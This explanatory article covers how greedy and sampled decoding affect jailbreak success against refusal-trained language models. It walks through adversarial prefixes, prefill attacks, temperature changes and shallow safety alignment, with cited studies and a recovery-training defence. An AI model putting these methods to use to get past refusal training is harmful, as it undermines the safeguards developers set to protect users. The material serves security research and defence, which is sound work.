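# Greedy and random decoding as attack surfaces in language models

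## How a model's probabilities become text

A language model is a program that computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a given text. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. Chat assistants build their replies by repeating this process.

Developers train language model assistants to refuse certain requests, and researchers have spent several years studying inputs that defeat this training. Most of that work concerns the wording of the prompt. The decoding rule also matters, because it determines whether an attacker who repeats a prompt can get a different reply, and whether a reply with a one-in-a-thousand chance can ever appear. In security research, a system's attack surface is the parts of it that an attacker can reach or influence, and in that sense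 the decoding rule is part of a language model's attack surface.

### Tokens, logits and the probability of a reply

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For the text so far, the model computes one real number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that for logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the probability of token *i* is

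$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Since *e* to any power is greater than zero, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this as the reason even absurd continuations keep some probability.

Suppose a developer has trained a reading-club assistant not to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and a user asks for the name. Suppose also that the reply can begin with only four tokens, "Sorry", "No", "Sure" and "Well", with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

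The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in place. For a prompt *x* and a reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum (here about −10.5). Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, so an unlikely opening can make a previously unlikely continuation likely.

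### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so in the toy case it opens with "Sorry" every time. This does not guarantee the most probable reply. If the best token after "Sorry" has probability 0.30 and the best after "No" has 0.95, the greedy pair has probability 0.19 and the pair that starts with "No" has 0.23. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) note that finding the most probable text exactly is intractable, and that practitioners commonly approximate it with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once.

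Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. With the early model GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search fell into repetitive loops, while sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. The other common rules change the probabilities before drawing a token.

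Temperature is a number *T* that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between the logits and gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps and raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.17. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As *T* approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding.

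Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*. Both then divide the surviving probabilities by their total, so that they again sum to 1:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j} \text{ for } i \text{ in the kept set } K, \qquad p'_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

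In the toy example, top-k sampling with *k* = 2 leaves "Sorry" at 0.73 and "No" at 0.27. With *p* = 0.9, the running total goes 0.64, 0.88, 0.97, so top-p sampling keeps three tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p because a fixed *k* doesn't suit every step. A small *k* makes the text bland when hundreds of words would do equally well, while a large *k* lets in unsuitable tokens when one or two words have nearly all the probability. Rescaling then makes those unsuitable tokens more likely.

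| Decoding rule | "Sorry" | "No" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (temperature 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Top-k, k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

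The chance of "Sure" ranges from 0 to 0.17 in that column, even though the model's logits are the same in every row. The settings also interact. If the software applies temperature before top-p, a top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps two tokens at temperature 0.5 and all four at temperature 2. Top-k with *k* = 2 keeps "Sorry" and "No" at any temperature.

### From a random number to a token

Sampling on an ordinary computer relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks random (Beckers, 2025, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*). The seed may come from the clock, the processor's running time or a constant in the source code.

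To choose a token, the software puts the tokens in a fixed order and keeps a running total of their probabilities. In the toy case at temperature 1, the running totals are 0.64, 0.88, 0.97 and 1. The generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the software picks the first token whose running total exceeds it. A draw of 0.70 selects "No" and a draw of 0.90 selects "Sure". At temperature 0.5, the totals become 0.87, 0.98, 0.998 and 1, so the same draw of 0.90 selects "No". The software uses the next number in the generator's sequence for the next token.

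Other methods select tokens with the same probabilities. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, can add seeded noise to the logits and take the token with the highest sum. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. Beckers observes that many such mappings from random numbers to tokens are compatible with the same probabilities. An outsider who knows the exact probabilities would still need the mapping and the generator's numbers to predict a particular draw, which is why some attacks target the generator.

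### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that refusal tokens get higher logits after certain requests. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the model answer them, used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals, and trained a copy of the model further on the resulting request-refusal pairs. In the toy case, "Sure" might have had the highest logit before such training and "Sorry" after it.

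The training does not change the decoding rule, which developers choose separately. The same trained model can run under greedy decoding, top-k or top-p. "Sure" also remains in the vocabulary with a softmax probability of 0.09, and the decoding rule determines whether it can appear in the output. Likewise, when Xu and colleagues examined the model Vicuna-7B under an attack that had made "Sure" the dominant first token, typical refusal openings such as "Sorry" were still among the top candidates.

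A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Xu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses the prompt that maximises the product of next-token probabilities for a reply that serves the attacker's goal. This describes attacks through the prompt, but an attacker who can alter the decoding settings may leave the prompt unchanged and change which replies the same probabilities produce.

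The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use a model that scores each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (maximally harmful), and they count a success when the score exceeds a threshold. For the detective novel, a rule that checks whether the reply contains the murderer's name would be enough. Under that rule, a reply that opens with "Sure" and then declines would not count as a success.

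The one-shot success rate is the share of requests for which the judge counts a single reply as a success. Success within N attempts is the share for which the judge counts at least one of N replies as a success. If every reply that opened with "Sure" gave the name away, one reply sampled at temperature 1 would succeed with probability 0.087, and at least one of ten independent replies would succeed with probability $1 - (1 - 0.087)^{10}$, or about 0.60. Under greedy decoding, both probabilities would be zero. According to Beyer and colleagues, the usual test in the literature scores one greedy reply per prompt.

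Both rates are averages over a set of requests, so they don't show how success varies between requests. A one-shot rate of 9% may mean that every request succeeds 9% of the time, so ten attempts would raise the rate to about 60%. It may also mean that 9% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so more attempts would not raise it.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, use a third measure, which counts an attack prompt as successful only if all *k* evaluations return a harmful verdict. This is easy to confuse with success within N attempts because both involve repetition, but more repetitions can only lower this figure, whereas they can only raise success within N attempts. A judge that is itself a sampled language model may also give different verdicts on the same reply, which is one of several reasons researchers dispute published rates.

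### What an attacker may have

An attacker with the model's weights can compute every logit for any prompt, run any decoding rule, and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a chosen reply. Researchers call attacks with this access white-box. Black-box attacks use only the model's outputs, some of which reveal more than others.

Some services return log-probabilities along with the text. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability that the reply begins with "Sure" from 0.09 to 0.12. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can detect this improvement immediately, even if the reply still begins with "Sorry". An attacker who sees only the text can't detect it under greedy decoding, and under sampling would have to estimate it from how often replies begin with "Sure". Telling 0.09 from 0.12 with reasonable confidence requires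 well over a thousand replies to each version of the prompt.

An attacker who sees only a model's text may still be able to control decoding settings such as temperature, but providers have been withdrawing that control. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Release Notes* that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept a temperature or a top-p value but not both. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reseller OpenRouter lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported and ignored. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion*, its reference page for developers, that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Where customers can't change these settings, the provider still has to choose a decoding rule for them.

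Control of the serving software is the most intrusive kind of access short of changing the weights. This software loads the model, groups incoming requests, applies the decoding rule and runs the random number generator. Anyone who controls it can replace the sampler without changing the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves has every kind of access, but only to that copy.

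### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable

The words "deterministic", "reproducible" and "predictable" mean different things for an attacker, though discussions of decoding often treat them as synonyms. A computation is deterministic if the same complete set of inputs always gives the same output. A reply is reproducible if a user who sends the same request again gets the same reply. It is predictable to an outsider who can work it out before seeing it.

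On real servers, the same prompt often gets different replies even under greedy decoding. In theory, it should get the same reply every time at temperature 0, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The number of other users online changes the batch size, which changes the order of addition inside the model. The server would return the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot see or control the other requests.

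The AI company tested this by asking a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant routines with versions whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The test used one prompt on one model, so it is weak evidence of where replies usually diverge. Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only where two tokens are almost tied. They are much too small to reverse the full-unit gap between "Sorry" and "No". But once one token differs, every later token has a different context, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism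 in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models small early differences can grow into divergent chains of thought.

Commercial models differ in how consistently they repeat an output at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at this setting and measured exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used harmless prompts because the provider's terms forbid jailbreaks, so the figures do not directly measure how often a successful attack would repeat.

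Random sampling, conversely, can be reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode in which the same input and seed always give the same sample, even above temperature 0. The mode slowed inference by about 34% on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and research. Setting a seed is less reliable for users who don't control the server. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that seeds do not guarantee full reproducibility and that providers' unannounced changes alter outputs over time.

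How well an outsider can predict a model's reply depends on what they know. If the weights are open and decoding is greedy, an attacker can compute the reply in advance on a private copy, unless two tokens are nearly tied. If the model is hosted and its weights are secret, the attacker cannot predict the first greedy reply but can expect a similar one when repeating the prompt. If the server samples using a hidden seed, even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model can know only the probabilities of different replies, although every step of the computation may be deterministic.

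## What deterministic decoding gives an attacker

Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of tokens. The argument that this helps an attacker has three steps:

1. Under greedy decoding a prompt has one reply, so one test settles whether the prompt works.
2. A target token appears in that reply if it is the most probable token at its step, however low its probability is.
3. A prompt that has worked once will therefore work again whenever anyone sends it.

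*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which opposes deterministic inference as a default, also says that determinism "makes discovered exploits reliably reproducible once found".

Deterministic decoding fixes one reply for each complete input, and the attacker's prompt is only part of that input. A chat assistant also receives a system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the user's message) and any earlier conversation. If the operator's software inserts today's date into the system prompt, the input changes every day, so an attacker who resends yesterday's prompt may get a different reply.

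Greedy decoding also forces an attacker whose prompt fails to change it, because repeating the same prompt gives the same refusal. Exact repetition lets developers reproduce a reported attack and check whether a fix stops it. Joshi and colleagues grant that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and regression testing.

### Five tokens under two decoding rules

Suppose an attacker wants a reading-club assistant's reply to start with five particular tokens, and a prompt gives each of them a probability of 0.6 when the previous ones have been generated. No other token can have a probability above 0.4 at any of these steps, so greedy decoding always produces all five. Sampling at temperature 1 produces them with probability $0.6^5$, or about 7.8%.

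Suppose a slightly worse prompt gives each target token a probability of 0.45 and a single rival token 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the rival at the first step, so it never emits the target opening. Sampling emits it with probability $0.45^5$, or 1.8%. The better prompt makes the opening about four times as likely under sampling, and guarantees it under greedy decoding.

Temperature moves the two prompts in opposite directions. If the remaining 0.4 in the first case also belongs to a single rival, the chances of the full opening are:

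| Decoding rule | Target tokens at 0.6 | Target tokens at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (temperature 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 15.9% | 1.0% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 5.1% | 2.4% |

At very high temperatures both columns approach 3.1%, the chance of five heads in five coin tosses. An attack that relies on its tokens being only slightly more likely than the alternatives therefore loses most of its success when the operator switches from greedy decoding to sampling. The switch also lets an attack that narrowly failed under greedy decoding succeed some of the time.

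Testing a prompt also takes fewer replies under greedy decoding, where one reply shows whether it works. An attacker who sampled ten replies to the better prompt at temperature 1 would see no success 45% of the time, and might discard the prompt. The attacker would need about 37 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the opening at least once.

### Rank and likelihood

Greedy success depends on rank. Write $u_t(v)$ for the logit of token *v* at step *t*, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Leaving exact ties aside, greedy decoding emits the target opening $y_1, \dots, y_n$ if and only if

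$$u_t(y_t) > \max_{v \neq y_t} u_t(v) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The usual searches for adversarial tokens maximise the log-probability of the target opening instead of testing whether greedy decoding produces it, because the log-probability shows partial progress. If a change to the prompt lifts a target token from tenth place to just below first, the greedy test fails both before and after, but the log-probability rises, so the search can keep the change. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute the gradient of the log-probability, whereas the pass-or-fail test is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient.

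If the probability of the whole opening exceeds 0.5, greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce it. That probability is a product of token probabilities, none greater than 1, so each of them must also exceed 0.5, and a token with more than half the probability must rank first. The same prompt also succeeds more than half the time under sampling at temperature 1, so an attacker who doesn't know the decoding rule has good reason to aim for this threshold.

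When a target token's probability is below 0.5, the likelihood of the target opening can be a poor guide to whether greedy decoding will produce it. Suppose prompt A gives the five target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45, with another token at 0.55 in the last place. Prompt B gives each target token 0.4 and no other token more than 0.3. The opening has a probability of 30% under A and 1% under B, so a search that maximises likelihood would choose A. Greedy decoding, however, emits the full opening under B and fails at the last token under A. The sum of log-probabilities can be high even if one target token ranks second, and it doesn't reflect that a token with a low probability can still rank first.

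An attacker who cares only about greedy decoding could maximise the smallest gap, across the target sequence, between a target token's logit and the highest logit of any other token at that position. This gap is positive exactly when the attack succeeds, and it changes gradually with the model's probabilities. But a search that stops as soon as the gap turns positive may leave it so small that a slight disturbance makes it negative again.

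### Illegal moves in chess

Chess is a harmless setting in which the success of an attack can be judged objectively. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Each model had 86 million parameters and predicted the next move from the moves so far, without seeing a board. In ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger collections chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time.

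The attacker played White and could make only legal moves. It won if the model, playing Black, answered with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest attack looked one step ahead. For each legal White move *w* after the game so far, *s*, it computed the highest probability that the model gave to any illegal answer, and then played the move for which this number was largest:

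$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \text{ legal}} \; \max_{a \text{ illegal}} M(a \mid s, w)$$

Here $M(a \mid s, w)$ is the model's probability for the answer *a*. The attack thus maximised the likelihood of an error, but under greedy decoding it succeeded only if the error ranked first.

Balogh and Jelasity compared it with weaker strategies, including random legal moves, the legal move that the model itself considered most probable, and the one it considered least probable. Their main tests used greedy decoding. Since a fixed strategy against a greedy model always produces the same game from the same position, they started from 1,000 different ten-move openings to obtain 1,000 different games. They then repeated the tests with top-k sampling at *k* = 4 and top-p sampling at *p* = 0.9, averaging three runs of each. For the model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, the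 shares of games in which White succeeded were:

| White's strategy | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ahead for the likeliest illegal answer | 97.2% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Legal move the model considers least probable | 51.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| Legal move the model considers most probable | 17.2% | 31.5% | 40.8% |

Sampling improved the weaker attacks in Balogh and Jelasity's table, but the strongest attack was already near its maximum success rate and barely changed. Its success rate sometimes fell, for example from 99.2% under greedy decoding to 96.5% under top-p on a model trained on the same games with a different objective. Their summary that every attack does better under sampling therefore doesn't hold for the strongest one. Roughly half of the strongest attack's greedy successes in the table's first row were false declarations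 that the game had ended, which also break the rules but are a less striking failure than an impossible move.

Sampling made more difference on a model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, where the strongest attack's success rate rose from about 39% under greedy decoding to 65% under top-k. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on competent play concentrate their probability on a few strategically good moves. If so, an illegal move would rarely rank first, but sampling could still select one ranked lower.

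Sampling also has many chances to produce an illegal move over a chess game. If each of Black's moves had a 1% chance of being illegal, at least one of 50 moves would be illegal 39% of the time. This accumulation may account for part of the rise under sampling, and it would also explain why even random play by White became more successful.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an objective that should suit sampling better, the total probability of all the illegal answers that top-k could reach. But against the Lichess model it raised greedy success to 48% and lowered top-k success to 56%. They suspect this happened because the attack scores whole moves, while the model applies the decoding rule to each of the two or three tokens in a move (a starting square, a destination and sometimes a promotion piece). Greedy decoding therefore doesn't always produce the most probable move.

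### Whether attacks survive a change of temperature

The chess attacker chose each move after seeing the model's last answer, so it could adapt to sampled answers. Its method was designed for greedy decoding and also worked under sampling, but this doesn't show that a fixed sequence of moves found under greedy decoding would still succeed if replayed under sampling. Jailbreak prompts are usually fixed before the model replies, so testing them at different temperatures gives more direct evidence about replay.

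Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, attacked open-weight reasoning models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss models, using greedy decoding by default. When they varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6, success rates stayed high and changed little. One would expect this if the attacks made compliance much more likely than refusal. A token with probability 0.99 at temperature 1, against a single alternative, still has probability 0.95 at temperature 1.6. Sampling may also replace one compliant sentence with another, which changes the reply but not the judge's verdict.

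Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found an attack whose success depended much more on temperature. They tested three published attacks on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. One, which uses log-probabilities to search for adversarial tokens, succeeded on 2% of requests at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. They conclude that this attack relies partly on randomness in decoding, and note that its inventors reported results at temperature 1.

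This resembles the column for target tokens at 0.45, where the attack makes compliance more likely but not the top choice. The evidence is thin, though. Park and colleagues used 50 requests for most of their experiments. With that sample size, the two rates would correspond to one success and ten, and ten successes are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%.

Park and colleagues ran three attacks under several system prompts. For the attack that searches with log-probabilities, the success rates under these system prompts were furthest apart at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose. For the attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, the rates were close together at temperature 0 and diverged as the temperature rose. For the attack in which another language model rewrites the request, the rates showed no clear trend and stayed between 0% and 18%.

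Under sampling, a prompt found with greedy decoding may work almost as often as before, and one that looked useless with greedy decoding may work a fifth of the time. Neither result shows the probability gap between compliant tokens and refusals, which would be the most direct way to predict what happens at another temperature. Published attacks are even harder to compare because, as Monteuuis and colleagues point out, most papers neither fix nor report the temperature.

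### Temperature 0 on real servers

In theory, a prompt has only one reply under greedy decoding, but this is only approximately true of hosted models. Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies to a single prompt with greedy decoding.

Batch size affects the order of addition because GPU routines called kernels divide a long sum among parallel units according to the size of the input. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting discrepancies pass from layer to layer and from token to token, sometimes changing which token the model outputs.

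The same prompt can produce different outputs because the server lacks batch invariance, the property that the output for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Programmers often blame parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order and so change how results are rounded. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete, because each kernel can give identical results whenever its input has the same shape. The software developer Simon Willison highlights Thinking Machines Lab's claim that outputs also vary with the batch on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips (Willison, 2025).

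In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, which have limited capacity. According to *DiFR* (2025), other users' tokens in the same batch can therefore also affect which sub-networks process a given token.

Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top scores are nearly tied, so the jailbreak prompts most likely to fail are those whose first compliant token scores barely above a refusal. A prompt should keep working if the compliant token leads by a wide margin at every step that decides between compliance and refusal, although the later wording of the response may vary.

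Joshi and colleagues note that final answers tend to be more stable than the exact text across repeated runs. A low exact-match rate, such as the one Monteuuis and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, therefore probably understates how often a successful attack would succeed again. However, Joshi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which accuracy on the same tasks changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0, so more than the wording can vary.

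*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might be able to use the numerical differences themselves to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load, though it doesn't demonstrate such an attack. The paper studies the differences as shifts in token probabilities, which also affect sampling above temperature 0.

Engineers can remove much of the variation with batch-invariant kernels, but these are slower. LMSYS reports a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines Lab's original version, well above the average for its own. Higher-precision arithmetic also helps by making the rounding errors smaller, and *LLM-42* proposes a method called verified speculation.

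These remedies make replay more reliable for both attackers and developers. However, as *DiFR* explains, batch-invariant kernels give identical results only if the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same, and real services often mix several types of processor. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites measurements in which changing the number or type of graphics processors, or the numerical precision, changed the outputs of reasoning models under greedy decoding. A prompt that an attacker perfects on a private copy of an open-weight model may therefore fail on a hosted copy with the same weights, especially if the chosen tokens were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

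## Adversarial prefixes and the opening of the reply

Many published attacks target only the first few words of the reply and rely on the model to finish an answer once it has begun one. An attacker who makes "Sure" more likely than "Sorry", for example, has changed only one token. Whether the model goes on to answer depends on how far into the reply its refusal training extends.

### Three things called a prefix

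Jailbreak papers use "prefix" for three different pieces of text. Suppose an attacker wants the reading-club assistant to write "Sure, the murderer is" followed by the name.

| Piece of text | Where it stands | Who writes it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix | In the prompt, before the request | The attacker's search program | The ability to send a prompt. Finding the tokens usually also takes gradients or log-probabilities from this model or a similar one |
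| Target opening | At the start of the reply | The model, if the attack works | A way to measure how likely the model is to produce it |
| Prefilled reply | At the start of the reply | The attacker | Control over the text of the reply |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the text of the reply. Some hosted services have also let customers write the first words of the reply, though developers have begun to remove this feature.

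With a prefilled reply, the decoding rule has no say in the first words. In the notation of Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the attacker fixes *k* tokens $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, and decoding starts at the next one with the probabilities

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

Adversarial tokens can make a model generate the same opening that a prefilled reply supplies. The model continues from that opening in both cases, but in the first the adversarial tokens are still in the prompt. Prefilling therefore lets researchers study what follows an opening without first searching for a prompt that produces it.

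### Where refusal is decided

Refusal training can make a forbidden answer rare by changing only the probabilities of the reply's first token. Suppose that before training, the reading-club assistant's logits for "Sorry", "No", "Sure" and "Well" were 0, −1, 2 and 1, which gives "Sure" a probability of 0.64. Training changes the logits to 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.09. If the murderer's name follows "Sure" 95% of the time before and after training, the share of sampled replies that open with "Sure" and give the name drops from 61% to 8%. Greedy decoding now always opens with "Sorry" and never gives the name. But when the reply already begins with "Sure", the assistant still gives the name 95% of the time.

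Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly works this way, and call the result shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had no refusal training. Their test set was HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful requests, for which they obtained harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed these answers to both versions and measured at each token how far the chat model's probabilities $p_i$ differed from the base model's $q_i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

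$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the toy case, the divergence is 1.52 at the first token, and it would be zero after "Sure" if training had changed nothing there. In both real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

A second experiment began the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal. This cut Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and Gemma-7B's from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models thus already complete a refusal once it has begun, and further training needs to supply little more than the opening. The chat model based on Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests.

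In the reverse experiment, the chat model's reply began with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses nearly all these requests when asked directly, but it gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% after forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse. Training that rewards or penalises the model's own replies has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that this training would penalise.

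Two later papers explain the pattern through gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if later tokens follow closely from earlier ones, their probabilities have small gradients, whatever objective the developers train on. For intuition, the derivative of a token's softmax probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a token at 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one at 0.99. Training steps from the base model therefore mainly change the early tokens, where the reply's direction is still open. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes the pattern as inevitable, which is too strong, since other training data can teach a model to refuse later in its reply.

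Fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further on their own examples, gives more direct evidence that the first tokens matter. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of the reply, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, which was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. After full training, the model gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 88.9% without it.

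The weakness also affects models released after 2024. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% on models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and obtained harmful replies from all of them. As a control, they sent each request 115 times without prefilled text, matching the number of attempts in the main test, so more tries alone do not explain the extra successes. Some large reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, resisted general-purpose openings better but were vulnerable to openings tailored to the model.

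Shallow training also explains why the decoding rule can matter so much. If a refusal in the opening is all that prevents a full answer, the chance of a full answer under sampling is roughly the chance of drawing an opening that doesn't refuse. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for attacks that change only temperature, top-k and top-p. In the toy case, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the probability of "Sure", and the rest of the answer then tends to follow.

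### Training refusal deeper into the reply

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model on replies that begin badly and then recover. For the reading club, an example would be "Sure, the murderer is the I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending." The text is deliberately incoherent, since nobody would write it and the model would hardly ever sample it.

Each training example has a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The procedure places the first *k* tokens of *h* in the reply and trains the model to continue with *r*. Half the time *k* is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. A second term trains the model to reproduce its original replies *y′* to harmless requests *x′*, so that it doesn't lose other abilities:

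$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and α, which Qi and colleagues set to 0.2, balances the two aims. They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests and measured the following success rates:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
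|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilled reply, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two other collections of harmful requests. General usefulness fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of replies that the automatic judge preferred dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

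The adversarial suffix kept more of its success than the other attacks, possibly because a suffix stays in the prompt and influences every later token, while a prefilled reply closely resembles the new training examples. Qi and colleagues caution that attacks designed against the remedy might defeat it. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

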